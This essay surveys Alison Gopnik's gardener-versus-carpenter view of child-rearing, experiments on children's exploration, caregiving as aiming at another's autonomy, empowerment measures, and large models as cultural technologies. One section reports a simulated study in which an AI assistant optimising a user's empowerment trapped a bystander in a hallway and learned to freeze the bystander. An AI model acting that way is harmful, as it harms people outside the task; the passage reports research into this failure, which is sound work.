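# Alison Gopnik's gardener and carpenter: caregiving as a model for building AI

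## The gardener, the carpenter and how children learn

Alison Gopnik is a developmental psychologist and philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how young children learn about the world from very little evidence. In *The Gardener and the Carpenter* (2016), she contrasts two ways of raising a child. In the carpenter model, the adult works to a plan and judges the work by how closely the grown child matches it, while in the gardener model, the adult protects a rich environment in which children can develop in ways nobody planned. Gopnik has since suggested that people could treat autonomous AI systems with the gardener's kind of care, which is one reason the book comes up in discussions of AI.

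Gopnik's connection with AI is older than that suggestion. She began in philosophy, asking how people come to know so much about the world when they receive only light at their eyes and moving air at their ears. In the Santa Fe Institute podcast interview *Alison Gopnik on Child Development, Elderhood, Caregiving, and A.I*, she describes children as the demonstration that a system capable of such learning can exist. AI researchers would like to build one. Many of their best-known products are large models, such as the language model behind a chatbot, which learn from very large collections of human-made text or images. Researchers also use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward signal which actions to repeat. Anyone who builds an AI system that acts on its own faces the alignment problem, which is how to make the system's goals agree with human goals.

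### The case against "parenting"

In the book's opening chapter, available as Macmillan's *Introduction*, Gopnik objects to how people now use the verb "to parent", to mean work aimed at producing a better, happier or more successful adult. On this view, parents can learn techniques for producing such adults, and how the child turns out shows how well the parents did. She counts about sixty thousand books in Amazon's parenting section, most of them with "how to" in the title.

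Gopnik's first reply is that people do not judge other kinds of love by their results. Nobody would rate a marriage by how much the husband's character had improved since the wedding. She also cites the writer Emily Rapp, whose son Ronan had Tay-Sachs disease and was certain to die before he was three. If the point of being a parent were the adult the child becomes, Rapp's care would have been pointless, and hardly anyone believes that.

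This establishes that care has a value apart from its product, but not whether shaping a child to a plan works. On that question, Gopnik claims that researchers can find very little reliable relation between the small variations in what parents do and how their children turn out. "From an empirical perspective, parenting is a mug's game," she writes. Robert VerBruggen quotes the passage with approval in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Long Shadow of the Nurture Assumption*.

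*Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) sets out the positive half of the case, which is evolutionary. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while human children in foraging societies do not support themselves until at least fifteen. A four-year-old's brain also uses more than 60 per cent of the body's calories at rest, compared with about 20 per cent for an adult's. Gopnik argues that a long childhood gives children time to learn while other people provide their food. Across birds, mammals and even insects, species with a longer immaturity and more parental investment tend to have larger brains for their size and to rely more on learning. Gopnik told the physicist Sean Carroll on the Mindscape podcast that crows may spend a year or two as dependent fledglings, whereas domestic chickens mature within weeks and are good from birth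 at a few things, such as pecking for grain.

The chicken's way suits a predictable world. Early humans faced a changing climate and moved often, and each generation altered the surroundings in which the next grew up. In such a world, a plan for a child prepares it for only one possible future. If the children in a generation try different things and turn out differently, some of them are likely to suit whatever comes. This is why Gopnik regards the messiness of children as an advantage.

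One weakness of the argument is that other explanations also fit the long human childhood, and Gopnik lists several. A large brain may simply take a long time to grow, or children may need the years to learn the difficult skills of adult hunters and foragers. If childhood was mainly for learning known skills, an adult with a clear idea of how a child should turn out seems less misguided. Explaining why childhood evolved also doesn't establish what parents today should want.

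Marcia Angell, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, argued that the gardener and the carpenter are both straw men, since very few parents are purely one or the other. Gardeners who plant tulip bulbs expect tulips, and Gopnik's own hope for a generation that is "robust and adaptable and resilient" sounded to her like a goal. She is right, but wanting a resilient child is a broader goal than wanting a surgeon, because it leaves the child's career open. Gopnik also limits the gardener model more than her title suggests. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she recommends play and exploration for children under about seven, and for older ones something like an apprenticeship, with a teacher who corrects mistakes and may be "quite mean" about it.

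### Exploring before exploiting

Gopnik thinks children learn much as scientists do. They form theories about what causes what, and revise them when the evidence contradicts them. They also run something like experiments. For example, in a video she has of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado, he bangs the spoon, picks the avocado up and turns it over, and gets almost none of it into his mouth.

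Although this is a very poor way to eat, it does teach something about spoons. Computer scientists call this tension the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Someone choosing a restaurant can exploit what they already know by going back to a reliable one, or explore by trying a new one, which may be worse but will teach them something. In most situations of any complexity, no one can compute the best mix. A common rule of thumb is to explore early, when there is most to learn and most time left to use it, and to exploit later.

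The same trade-off arises when a mind searches for a good hypothesis. A program that accepts only improvements will stop at a hypothesis that beats the ones close to it, even if a better one lies further away. Simulated annealing, named after the metalworker's practice of heating metal and letting it cool slowly, avoids this by sometimes accepting a change for the worse. In the usual version, the program accepts a change that worsens its score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is called the temperature. If Δ is 1, it accepts the change about 61 times in 100 at temperature 2, and less than once in 100 at temperature 0.2. The program starts at a high temperature, which lets it search widely, and settles as the temperature falls. Gopnik told the Mindscape podcast that childhood "is essentially evolution's way of doing simulated annealing".

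Cooling is an analogy, and openness to unlikely explanations does not decline steadily with age. Gopnik and her colleagues gave causal puzzles to people from preschool age to adulthood. Teenagers resembled adults on puzzles about machines, but on puzzles about why people act as they do, they were more open to an unlikely explanation than either adults or school-age children. Her evidence on how carers affect exploration is more limited, though suggestive. Young rats will approach a cue that leads to a shock, apparently for the information, and Gopnik notes that they do so most when their mother is present. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in preschoolers.

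### Two experiments

If children search more widely than adults, they should sometimes beat adults at the same task. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues tested this in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), using a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when the experimenter puts certain blocks on it. Their second experiment had 74 children, just under five years old on average, and 82 undergraduates. One group first saw single blocks set off the machine. Another saw that only a particular pair set it off, which is the more unusual kind of rule. A baseline group got no training.

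Everyone then watched the same trials with three new blocks, D, E and F. D failed to turn on the machine alone three times, and E failed alone once. D and F together turned it on twice, and all three together did so once. Nobody saw F tried alone, so F might be enough by itself, or the machine might need both D and F. The experimenter asked which blocks to use to turn the machine on. After the training with pairs, 20 of 25 children chose a set that included D, compared with 9 of 28 adults. Most of the adults (18 of 28) used a single block despite that training. After the single-block training, only 3 of 25 children included D and none used more than one block, so the children trained with pairs were not simply adding extra blocks.

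Lucas and colleagues explain the gap by what each group believed beforehand. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the training evidence is ten times as likely if the machine needs a pair as if it does not. An adult who starts with odds of 1 to 50 on the pair rule ends at 10 to 50, or about 17 per cent. A child who starts at 1 to 3 ends at 10 to 3, or about 77 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the child has less experience to overcome. The child's advantage therefore depends on the rule being unusual. When the world behaves as usual, the adult's bias helps, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge. The procedures also differed, since the adults sat in small groups and wrote their answers down, while the children answered aloud and alone. Still, Gopnik reports that her group found the same pattern among low-income families in Peru and among children in Head Start, the American preschool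 programme for poor families.

The other experiment examines how adults affect this openness. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. In one condition, the experimenter announced that she would show how the toy worked and pulled out the squeaker. In another, she did the same, then broke off and hurried away to attend to something she had forgotten. In a third, she set off the squeaker as if by accident, and in a fourth, she only showed the toy. Each child then played alone for as long as they liked.

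| What the adult did | Children | Seconds of play | Kinds of action | Functions found besides the squeaker (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeaker | 25 | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 20 | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Set it off "by accident" | 20 | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Showed only the toy | 20 | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The children who had a complete lesson explored least on every measure. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that this was sensible. A child might start out thinking the toy is equally likely to only squeak or to both squeak and light up. An accidental squeak gives no evidence about the light. But a helpful teacher who knew about the light would probably have shown it. If such a teacher would do so nine times in ten, a lesson on the squeaker alone raises the chance that the toy only squeaks from 50 to about 91 per cent. Children whose lesson was interrupted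 saw the same demonstration but could not tell whether more was coming, and they kept exploring.

Teaching may not always limit exploration. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers with a similar toy and added a condition in which the child found a function unaided and the adult then said that this was how one could play with the toy. Those children went on to try an average of 5.75 kinds of action, close to the average of about 6.1 among children who had no lesson. Children who watched the adult demonstrate the function and heard the same remark tried 4.44. The replication was partial, since length of play hardly differed between groups, and when Zsoldos and Király pooled their conditions, teaching was still associated with somewhat less variety. But the order seems to matter a good deal. An adult who lets the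 child explore first can apparently teach without reducing curiosity much, which is roughly Angell's point that instruction and learning by doing can go together.

This evidence covers only a few minutes with a toy, so it doesn't show whether a childhood full of lessons makes a less inventive adult. Gopnik doesn't claim to know, and according to *The Case for 'Messy' Parenting* (The Journal of Wild Culture, 2017), she says it is too soon to tell whether "helicopter" parenting harms children.

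### The twin-study objection

The large literature on how families affect adults is awkward for nearly everyone who gives advice to parents. Behaviour geneticists divide the variation in a trait into a part due to genes (A), a part due to the shared environment, meaning whatever else makes children raised in one home alike (C), and a part due to everything else (E). Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half. In the simplest model, the correlation is therefore A + C between identical twins and ½A + C between fraternal twins, so C is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, C is zero. The correlation between adoptive siblings, who share a home but no genes, gives a more direct estimate of C.

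C, the contribution of the shared environment, is usually small. According to The Infinitesimal's *Book Review*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer summed up decades of such work in 2000 in three "laws" of the field, one of which was that growing up in the same family matters less than genes. The Institute for Family Studies article cites a 2015 review of millions of twin pairs, in which the shared environment had little effect on about 70 per cent of traits, while genes typically explained about half the variation. Religion is one exception, with a shared-environment contribution of 35 per cent, and nobody disputes that severe deprivation does harm.

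Gopnik uses these results against the carpenter model, but they seem to count equally against the gardener model. If growing up in one home rather than another has so little lasting effect, it is hard to see what the gardener's care achieves.

Gopnik replies in Conversations with Tyler that researchers have looked for the wrong kind of effect. A protected child can safely try more things, so good care should widen the range of outcomes without changing the average. Siblings in a caring family could then differ more from one another, and a method that measures resemblance would not detect the effect.

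An invented example shows that the arithmetic is sound. Eight families each have two adopted children who share no genes, and each child gets a score as an adult for how adventurous their career has been.

| Home | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 | 50 |
| Protective | 30, 30 | 30, 70 | 70, 30 | 70, 70 | 50 |

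In a restrictive home, a child who scores 45 is as likely to have a sibling at 55 as at 45, and in a protective home, a child who scores 30 is as likely to have a sibling at 70 as at 30. The sibling correlation is zero within each kind of home and across all eight families, so an adoption study would estimate that the shared environment has no effect. Yet children in protective homes score 20 points from the average, and children in restrictive homes only 5. Protective homes quadruple the spread of scores, but the standard analysis attributes that whole effect to the nonshared environment (E).

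Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* suggests that parents could also matter without raising C if they affect each child differently. Both ideas allow for parental influence, but a zero correlation would also appear if homes had no effect, so it is not evidence for Gopnik's reply. In the interview, she supports that reply with ecology and her garden, not measurements on siblings.

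Gopnik cites a finding by Turkheimer. As she reports it, twins in upper-class families resembled each other much more than twins in poorer ones, because a small difference in circumstances can change the course of a poor child's life but matters less to a rich child. This supports her case against anyone who treats the genetic share of a trait as fixed. But it strains the variability reply, because if money buys protection and protection lets siblings diverge, the richer twins should have been less alike.

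One possible answer is that wealth is not the same as care, since the anxious carpenters in Gopnik's book are mostly middle-class. Another is that protection frees each child to follow its own bent, which is partly inherited. Identical twins would then grow more alike in better homes, while ordinary siblings grew less alike. That would reconcile the finding with the reply, but it would also mean that much of what good care brought out was genetic difference. Her interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, made the related argument that as societies grow richer, nearly everything will come to depend on genes. Gopnik answered with the example of smoking, where the genetic contribution looked larger once restrictions had left only people with a strong tendency to smoke. She added that one could argue the opposite of Cowen's view, since a safer world allows more variety. But the genetic share rose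 under opposite conditions in her two cases, with restriction among smokers and, if Cowen reads the twin result correctly, with comfort among families.

Better data could settle whether protective care makes siblings turn out more different from one another. Researchers would need to rate the warmth and freedom of many homes while the children were small, separately from income, and decades later measure how many points apart siblings score on each trait, rather than how strongly their scores correlate. They would have to choose the traits beforehand, because good care should widen the spread of interests and occupations but narrow the spread of health, and neglect can also drive siblings apart when one copes and the other does not. Identical twins would be the most informative. If protection gives children room to differ, identical twins should differ more in warmer homes. If it instead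 lets children follow inherited inclinations, identical twins should differ less in those homes and ordinary siblings should differ more.

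## Care that aims at another's autonomy

In her later work, Gopnik treats the gardener's care for a child as one case of the care people also give to ageing parents, sick partners, students and friends. *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (Gopnik, 2023) describes such care as asymmetric, because the carer has abilities or resources that the other person lacks, and altruistic, because the carer expects no return. It is also usually local, meaning that it attaches to particular people, as when a nursing-home worker stays for old Mr Smith rather than for the elderly in general.

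*How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* (Thomas, Steele and colleagues, 2025), which Gopnik co-wrote, compares care with friendship and dominance. Friends take turns, and a friendship will eventually wear out if one friend never cooks a meal, but a parent may cook for decades without expecting the child to do the same. Care looks more like dominance, because one side has more power. But under dominance the weaker party serves the stronger one's goals, while a carer uses their greater power to serve the weaker party.

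Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) argue in *The Social Science of Caregiving* that nurses can fit this definition despite being paid, because someone other than the patient usually pays them and because paid carers often feel real altruism towards the people they look after. Gopnik knows a home nurse who shopped for her patients and set rat traps in their rooms, although no insurer paid for either.

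### Care and the standard moral theories

Gopnik argues that philosophers have neglected care because it fits their main theories badly. Utilitarians want the greatest good for the greatest number and count everyone equally. Looking after a dying child may burden the carers more than it benefits the child, yet most people find it admirable. Kantians look for rules that bind everybody alike, such as "do not lie", but a parent feels a duty to feed their own child that they do not feel toward a stranger's child with the same needs. Social-contract theorists explain cooperation as a bargain between independent people who each gain from it, but a baby cannot bargain.

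A Kantian or a utilitarian could stretch their theory to cover care. Gopnik answers with a "Cinderella principle": if an idea needs that much stretching, we should look for one that fits better. Kantian theory needs less stretching than she suggests, because "Parents should look after their own children" is a rule that everyone can follow, even though it tells each parent to favour different children. A utilitarian can likewise argue that children do better with a few devoted adults each than they would if every adult owed every child the same. But neither argument describes the carer's own reason for acting, since a father who gets up at night for a crying baby is thinking about the baby rather than a moral rule or the welfare of children in general.

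Gopnik acknowledges that partiality also has a drawback, since intense devotion to one's own family can go with indifference or even hostility to people outside it.

### Three things a carer can aim at

Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik distinguish three aims of care, which can call for different actions. Their example is an elderly father who insists on eating badly and on staying in a house that may no longer be safe. If his daughter aimed at his objective good, she would cook him healthier meals and press him to move. If she aimed at what he himself wants, she would bring the food he likes and help him stay. If she aimed at his autonomy, she would give him the means to run his own life and leave the decision to him. She might put in a stair rail, give him an alarm he can wear and drive him to see some flats.

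Serving a person's autonomy can look like serving their wishes, but someone who only serves wishes takes them as they are. Gopnik points out that part of a teacher's or therapist's job is to help people form their own desires, which may be quite different from the teacher's or therapist's. Similarly, parents often have to provide money, time and schooling for goals their teenager has not yet thought of.

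Aiming at autonomy does not settle every case. If the father has dementia and can no longer weigh the danger of the stairs, a rail and an alarm will not enable him to make the decision himself, and the daughter must again choose between his safety and his wishes.

### Planning for the carer's absence

Max Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist at the University of Washington, has tried to express the aim of autonomy mathematically. In *Computational Principles of Caregiving* (2024), he proposed that caring actions maximise the other person's utility at a later point, when that person has to act alone. Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' *The cognitive science of caregiving* (2025), which summarises a conference symposium, presents a version with two periods. The carer and the learner are together in the first, and the learner is alone in the second. If U₁ and U₂ are the learner's utility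 in the two periods, a mere helper chooses the action c that maximises the expected value of U₁, while a carer chooses the c that maximises the expected value of U₂.

Suppose a child is learning to tie shoes, and each morning that ends with tied shoes is worth one point. In this invented example, the child starts with a 10 per cent chance of tying them alone, and twenty mornings of practice would raise that steadily to 90 per cent. If the parent ties the shoes, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

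| What the parent does | First 20 mornings | Next 100 mornings, with the child alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ties the shoes | 20 | 10 |
| Lets the child try | 10 | 90 |

A helper ties a child's shoes, whereas a carer lets the child try, giving up 10 points now to gain 80 later. But if the child is two years old and practice would raise the chance of later being able to tie them only from 1 to 2 per cent, the gain is one point, and a lasting hatred of shoes could easily outweigh it. Kleiman-Weiner uses the same reasoning to explain why some exposure to manageable risks may prepare a child better than complete protection.

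People seem to think of care in roughly this way, as aiming at another's autonomy. In *Preparing a learner for an independent future* (2025), Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner found that participants would give up some immediate efficiency to improve a learner's knowledge, but only if the knowledge would be useful later.

Taken literally, though, the model gives the first period no weight. Emily Rapp's son Ronan was never going to have a second period, so the model would assign no value to anything she did for him. Judging care by how the child fares later is also close to what Gopnik dislikes about the carpenter, although the carpenter picks the goals, while in Kleiman-Weiner's model the later utilities belong to the learner. Giving the first period some weight would let the model value Rapp's care for Ronan, and it would not change the answer in the shoe example if every morning counted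 equally (100 points against 30). But someone would still have to decide how much a child's present happiness counts against its future.

### Why parents take over

Many parents tie their child's shoes instead of waiting for the child to do it. The Yale psychologists Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard, who also spoke at the symposium, treat this as a decision parents make each time, not only as a fixed parenting style. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models a parent who keeps choosing between waiting and taking over while a child struggles. Let q be the parent's estimate of the chance that the next try succeeds, b the extra value of the child's doing it alone, and c the downside of waiting through one more try. Each failure lowers q, so the rule is simply to wait as long as q × b is greater than c.

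Suppose b is 10 and c is 1, so waiting is worthwhile while q is above 10 per cent. One parent starts as if the child had already succeeded once in five tries, which puts q at 20 per cent. Each failure adds a try, so after five failures q is 10 per cent and the parent has nothing to gain by waiting. A parent who starts from one success in nine tries reaches that point after one failure.

Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents at a children's museum, whose four- and five-year-olds had to put on unfamiliar hockey gear in 11 steps. Half the parents first read that getting dressed builds skills such as problem-solving, and the other half read that it would help the child engage with the museum. Parents did more of the steps themselves when they thought the child less capable, when the step was harder and when they had read the note about engaging with the museum.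 Parents who thought their child highly capable did not clearly do more on harder steps. One weakness is that parents rated their child's ability afterwards, so having just taken over several steps may have led some to give a lower rating.

At the symposium, Shachnai and Leonard reported data from over 400 American parents and their preschoolers. Parents' beliefs about the child's ability, and about the drawbacks and rewards of letting the child try, affected how much they took over. Parents often misjudged the child's ability and how much the child would gain from trying.

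In *Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices* (2025), Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard measured part of the error by asking 100 parents how much of various tasks their four- or five-year-old could do without physical help. On average, the answers were about 20 percentage points below what children of that age can do. Parents also thought children would need 5.5 minutes for the hockey gear, but the average was 2.8. Those parents may have known something about their own child that was not reflected in the average, but another 30 parents also underestimated their own children, who did the tasks afterward. Earlier researchers had found parents accurate or too optimistic, but mostly on one-step tasks such as counting objects, which need less persistence than getting dressed.

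Parents take over less when they see more value in the child's effort. Shachnai, Asaba and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting*, found this effect when researchers presented getting dressed as a chance to learn. Leonard and Shachnai, in *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood*, reported a reduction of 50 per cent.

Parents sometimes have a good reason to take over a child's task. A parent who would lose pay by arriving late, for example, has a good reason to tie the child's shoes. Lower-income parents take over more often, which complicates the idea that overparenting is a middle-class habit. In the survey of 100 parents, income made no clear difference to how far parents underestimated their children, so the explanation may be what parents lose by letting children do things themselves. Shachnai and Leonard are now studying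 this.

### Empowerment

No parent knows what a child will want in twenty years, and Kleiman-Weiner accepts that the best strategy in his model is generally too hard to compute. One approximation he suggests is to maximise the learner's empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced this measure in 2005 to describe how much control an agent has over what happens next, whatever its goals are. In symbols:

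E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the agent's present situation, A is its action or sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting situation, and p(a) is how often the agent takes each action. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The "max" means that empowerment is the largest value of I that any mix of actions can produce.

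If two actions reliably lead to two different outcomes, empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With eight actions and eight outcomes, it is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, use the example of a light switch and a dimmer. A switch gives 1 bit and a dimmer with eight settings gives 3, but a dimmer that jumps to a random brightness at every turn gives zero, because the chosen setting has no effect on the brightness. A dimmer that goes to the chosen setting half the time, and otherwise to one of the other seven at random, gives only about 0.6 bits, less than the switch.

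Yiu and colleagues, who include Gopnik, think empowerment may help explain how children learn about causes. They hold that knowing one thing causes another means knowing that changing the first would change the second, so a child who looks for control will discover causes along the way. Looking only for novelty works less well, because a program that does this can get stuck on television static, which always supplies new information but can't be controlled.

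To test whether people look for variety and control together, Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. One machine made stars of the same size whichever slot was used, another made stars that matched the size of the slot, and the last made stars of random sizes. The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked participants to make an extra-small star. The right choice was the new slot on the size-matching machine, and 46 per cent of children and 81 per cent of adults chose it, compared with the third expected from guessing. When participants picked a machine to keep for making new things, 49 per cent of children and 75 per cent of adults chose the size-matching machine. For play, 59 per cent of adults still chose it, but the children's choices were spread about evenly over all three.

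In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine controlled a star's size and left its brightness to chance, and the other did the reverse. When the goal was to make things bigger, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the machine that controlled size.

These results show that fairly young children can tell control from variety, but not that they want control for its own sake. Most of the tasks had a goal, and anyone trying to reach it would choose the controllable machine. The question about play is a fairer test, and there the children showed no preference. Experiments with babies in the 1970s provide better evidence of a desire for control itself. The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, and three-month-olds learned to kick to make the mobile move. In this and similar experiments, babies kept going after they had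 mostly stopped watching the mobile, glancing only briefly to check that it had worked.

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a person's own ideas. The actions are edits to the person's model of the world, and the outcomes are the models those edits can produce. They call this representational empowerment. In one experiment, 70 people investigated flasks in an alchemy game and chose how finely to observe them. The most common choice (43 per cent) was a medium setting, which gave enough detail for the task without too much noise. Representational empowerment predicted these choices best, although ordinary empowerment better predicted which flask people would change. The idea is useful for thinking about care because teaching a child to read gives the child little new control that day but a great deal more to think with later.

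### Empowerment as an aim of care

Empowerment is an appealing aim because the carer does not have to guess anyone's goals. However, it counts options regardless of whether they are worth having. A reliable choice among eight flavours of ice cream scores 3 bits, while a choice between staying in a violent home and leaving it scores 1 bit. The score also depends on how one describes the world, which *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) lists as an open question. If the description distinguishes eight shades of paint but only two kinds of school, a child gains more empowerment from choosing a bedroom colour than from choosing a school.

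Carers must also sometimes stop children who unknowingly pursue something dangerous, as Lindsey Powell, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, pointed out at the symposium. A stair gate, for example, lowers a toddler's empowerment in the short term. It preserves more empowerment over a longer period, because a serious fall would remove far more options than the gate does. But empowerment is hardest to calculate over long periods, because the number of possible action sequences grows so quickly. With only four possible actions, there are more than a million different sequences of ten.

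The longer view does not help with adults who give up options on purpose. A woman who enters a convent has fewer choices afterwards, so a carer who wanted to maximise her empowerment would try to talk her out of it. But a carer who cared about her autonomy would not if she had thought it through. Autonomy includes forming goals and committing to them, while empowerment measures only the means of pursuing them.

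Another difficulty arises when an assistant helps one person while another is present. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner call empowerment a promising approach to care, but note that earlier researchers had assumed one assistant and one person. Their longer paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), puts a simulated user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each have to touch a key and then reach a star, and both can stand on the star at once, so both can succeed. The assistant learns to maximise an estimate of the user's empowerment without knowing anyone's goal.

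In one layout, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box aside, and this trapped the bystander in a hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way. In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so. Yang and colleagues then generated 110 variations of the hallway layout, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them.

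That figure comes from a narrow set of variations. They moved only the key and the star, neither of which is part of the assistant's objective, and kept the same walls, boxes and starting positions. In all four exceptions, the star was in the hallway, where it prevented the assistant from blocking the way with the box. Yang and colleagues also say that the problem requires some kind of bottleneck, and that they placed the user in a corner to make the contrast as sharp as possible. But homes and hospitals have many bottlenecks, including narrow corridors and the attention of a single nurse.

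The assistant's behaviour resembles the partiality that worries Gopnik in human carers. Yang and colleagues tried a utilitarian remedy, rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment then rose in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user, whom the assistant was supposed to help, earned significantly less reward than before. A rule closer to care would be to empower the user as far as possible without leaving the bystander worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. In the hallway, at least, this rule would not have left the user worse off.

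## Large models as cultural technologies

The AI assistant that trapped a bystander in a hallway was an agent, a system that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings and responding to what happens. Gopnik thinks people wrongly picture chatbots as agents too. In Conversations with Tyler, she calls this the golem view, after the clay figure brought to life by its maker in Jewish legend, usually with bad results. In her view, a large model is a cultural technology, a tool like writing or a library that gives people access to what others have learned.

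### The argument

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argue that large models learn from text and images people made, so people had to find out first whatever the models pick up about the world. The training also has the wrong aim for finding things out. A language model learns to predict the next item in a text, and its developers then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. It can do well at both by producing what people would write or like, whether or not it is true. Yiu and colleagues therefore object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word implies that the model can normally tell what is real, and they don't think it can.

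Yiu and colleagues' remaining premise is that intelligent agents, such as children and scientists, discover new things by acting on the world and revising their beliefs when the results surprise them. They contrast this truth-seeking with transmission, which passes on beliefs and skills whether or not they are correct. The two can conflict. Children who watch an adult carry out a complicated procedure often copy every step, including the useless ones. This copying preserves difficult skills, but someone who doesn't know which steps matter will struggle to adapt the procedure.

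If all this is right, a large model is more like a library than a mind. It can still produce some novelty. Yiu and colleagues accept that models can generalise, for example by inferring that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf than a two-foot one does. But they doubt that learning from text and images is enough for discoveries that go well beyond what people already know.

Gopnik had presented the idea in "What AI Still Doesn't Know How to Do", a Wall Street Journal column published in July 2022, about a month after a Google engineer said one of the company's language models was sentient. Her later essay "Stone Soup AI" adapts the folk tale in which travellers promise villagers soup made from a stone, then persuade them to improve it with vegetables and meat. In her version, technology executives promise intelligence from a few algorithms, then ask the public for its writing and pictures,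 its ratings of the answers and its skill in asking questions. The resulting soup is good, but nearly all the ingredients come from the public.

Gopnik developed the argument with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in the journal Science in March 2025. They write that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

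Large models can be important without being intelligent agents. Gopnik told Tyler Cowen that a kitten is an intelligent agent but probably won't change the world much, whereas print did.

### What "social technology" adds

Farrell and colleagues also compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which they call social technologies, because a large model blends and reworks its sources, whereas a library lends out books as they were written. A baker buying flour needs to know the price, but not whether it rose because of a bad harvest or a closed railway. The price summarises what many people know and want. Election results and a country's gross domestic product (GDP) are summaries too. All of these summaries are "lossy", meaning that nobody can recover the full detail from them. A large model is a lossy summary of a huge body of text or images, and people can use it to turn that material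 into something new, such as a song or a plain-language version of a difficult argument.

People who rely on a summary can miss whatever it leaves out. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis began. Large models tend to be most accurate about things common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. Farrell and colleagues worry that this could make culture more uniform, but they also suggest that models representing different perspectives could debate one another.

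Farrell and Shalizi restated the argument in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, focusing on who gains and who loses from a summary. One of their examples is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners could mix good grain with worse until the blend barely qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt robbed, but found it hard to explain how a technical-looking system was cheating them.

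Something similar could happen when governments use language models. Senior officials in China have judged provincial administrators by figures such as GDP, and the administrators have learned to manipulate the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if the officials turn to reports written by a language model, the administrators will start manipulating the documents the model draws on.

Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to think of large models as agents in the making, but their analysis of bureaucracy does not depend on this claim. They say that summaries would still be lossy even if something close to artificial general intelligence produced them. An AI agent that judged administrators by their own paperwork would face the same problem as a simpler program, so one can accept their analysis of power and still regard some AI systems as agents.

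### Tools and their substitutes

If large models mainly pass on what people have written, they should be better at identifying the usual uses of objects than the unusual ones. Yiu and colleagues tested this on 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models, using problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which goes with a compass but can't do the job, a round-bottomed teapot, which one can trace around, and a stove. In one task, participants chose the object that went best with the usual tool. In the other, they chose the object that could replace it. Random guessing would be correct about 33 per cent of the time in either task.

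| | Chose what goes with the tool (%) | Chose what could replace it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Every model did worse at finding a replacement than at matching objects, and text-davinci-003 scored far below chance because it kept choosing objects like the ruler.

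These results are from 2023, and even then GPT-4 was not far behind. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 points, while the children trailed the adults by 10.5, yet nobody concluded that children struggle with tool innovation. They wrote 20 four-option problems that could not have been in any model's training data. A hundred British adults averaged about 86 per cent. GPT-4o scored about 12 points lower when it had to answer immediately, but reached 85 per cent when told to assess each object first. It consistently identified that a swimming cap could carry water and that a wig could sweep a floor, while GPT-3.5 almost never did.

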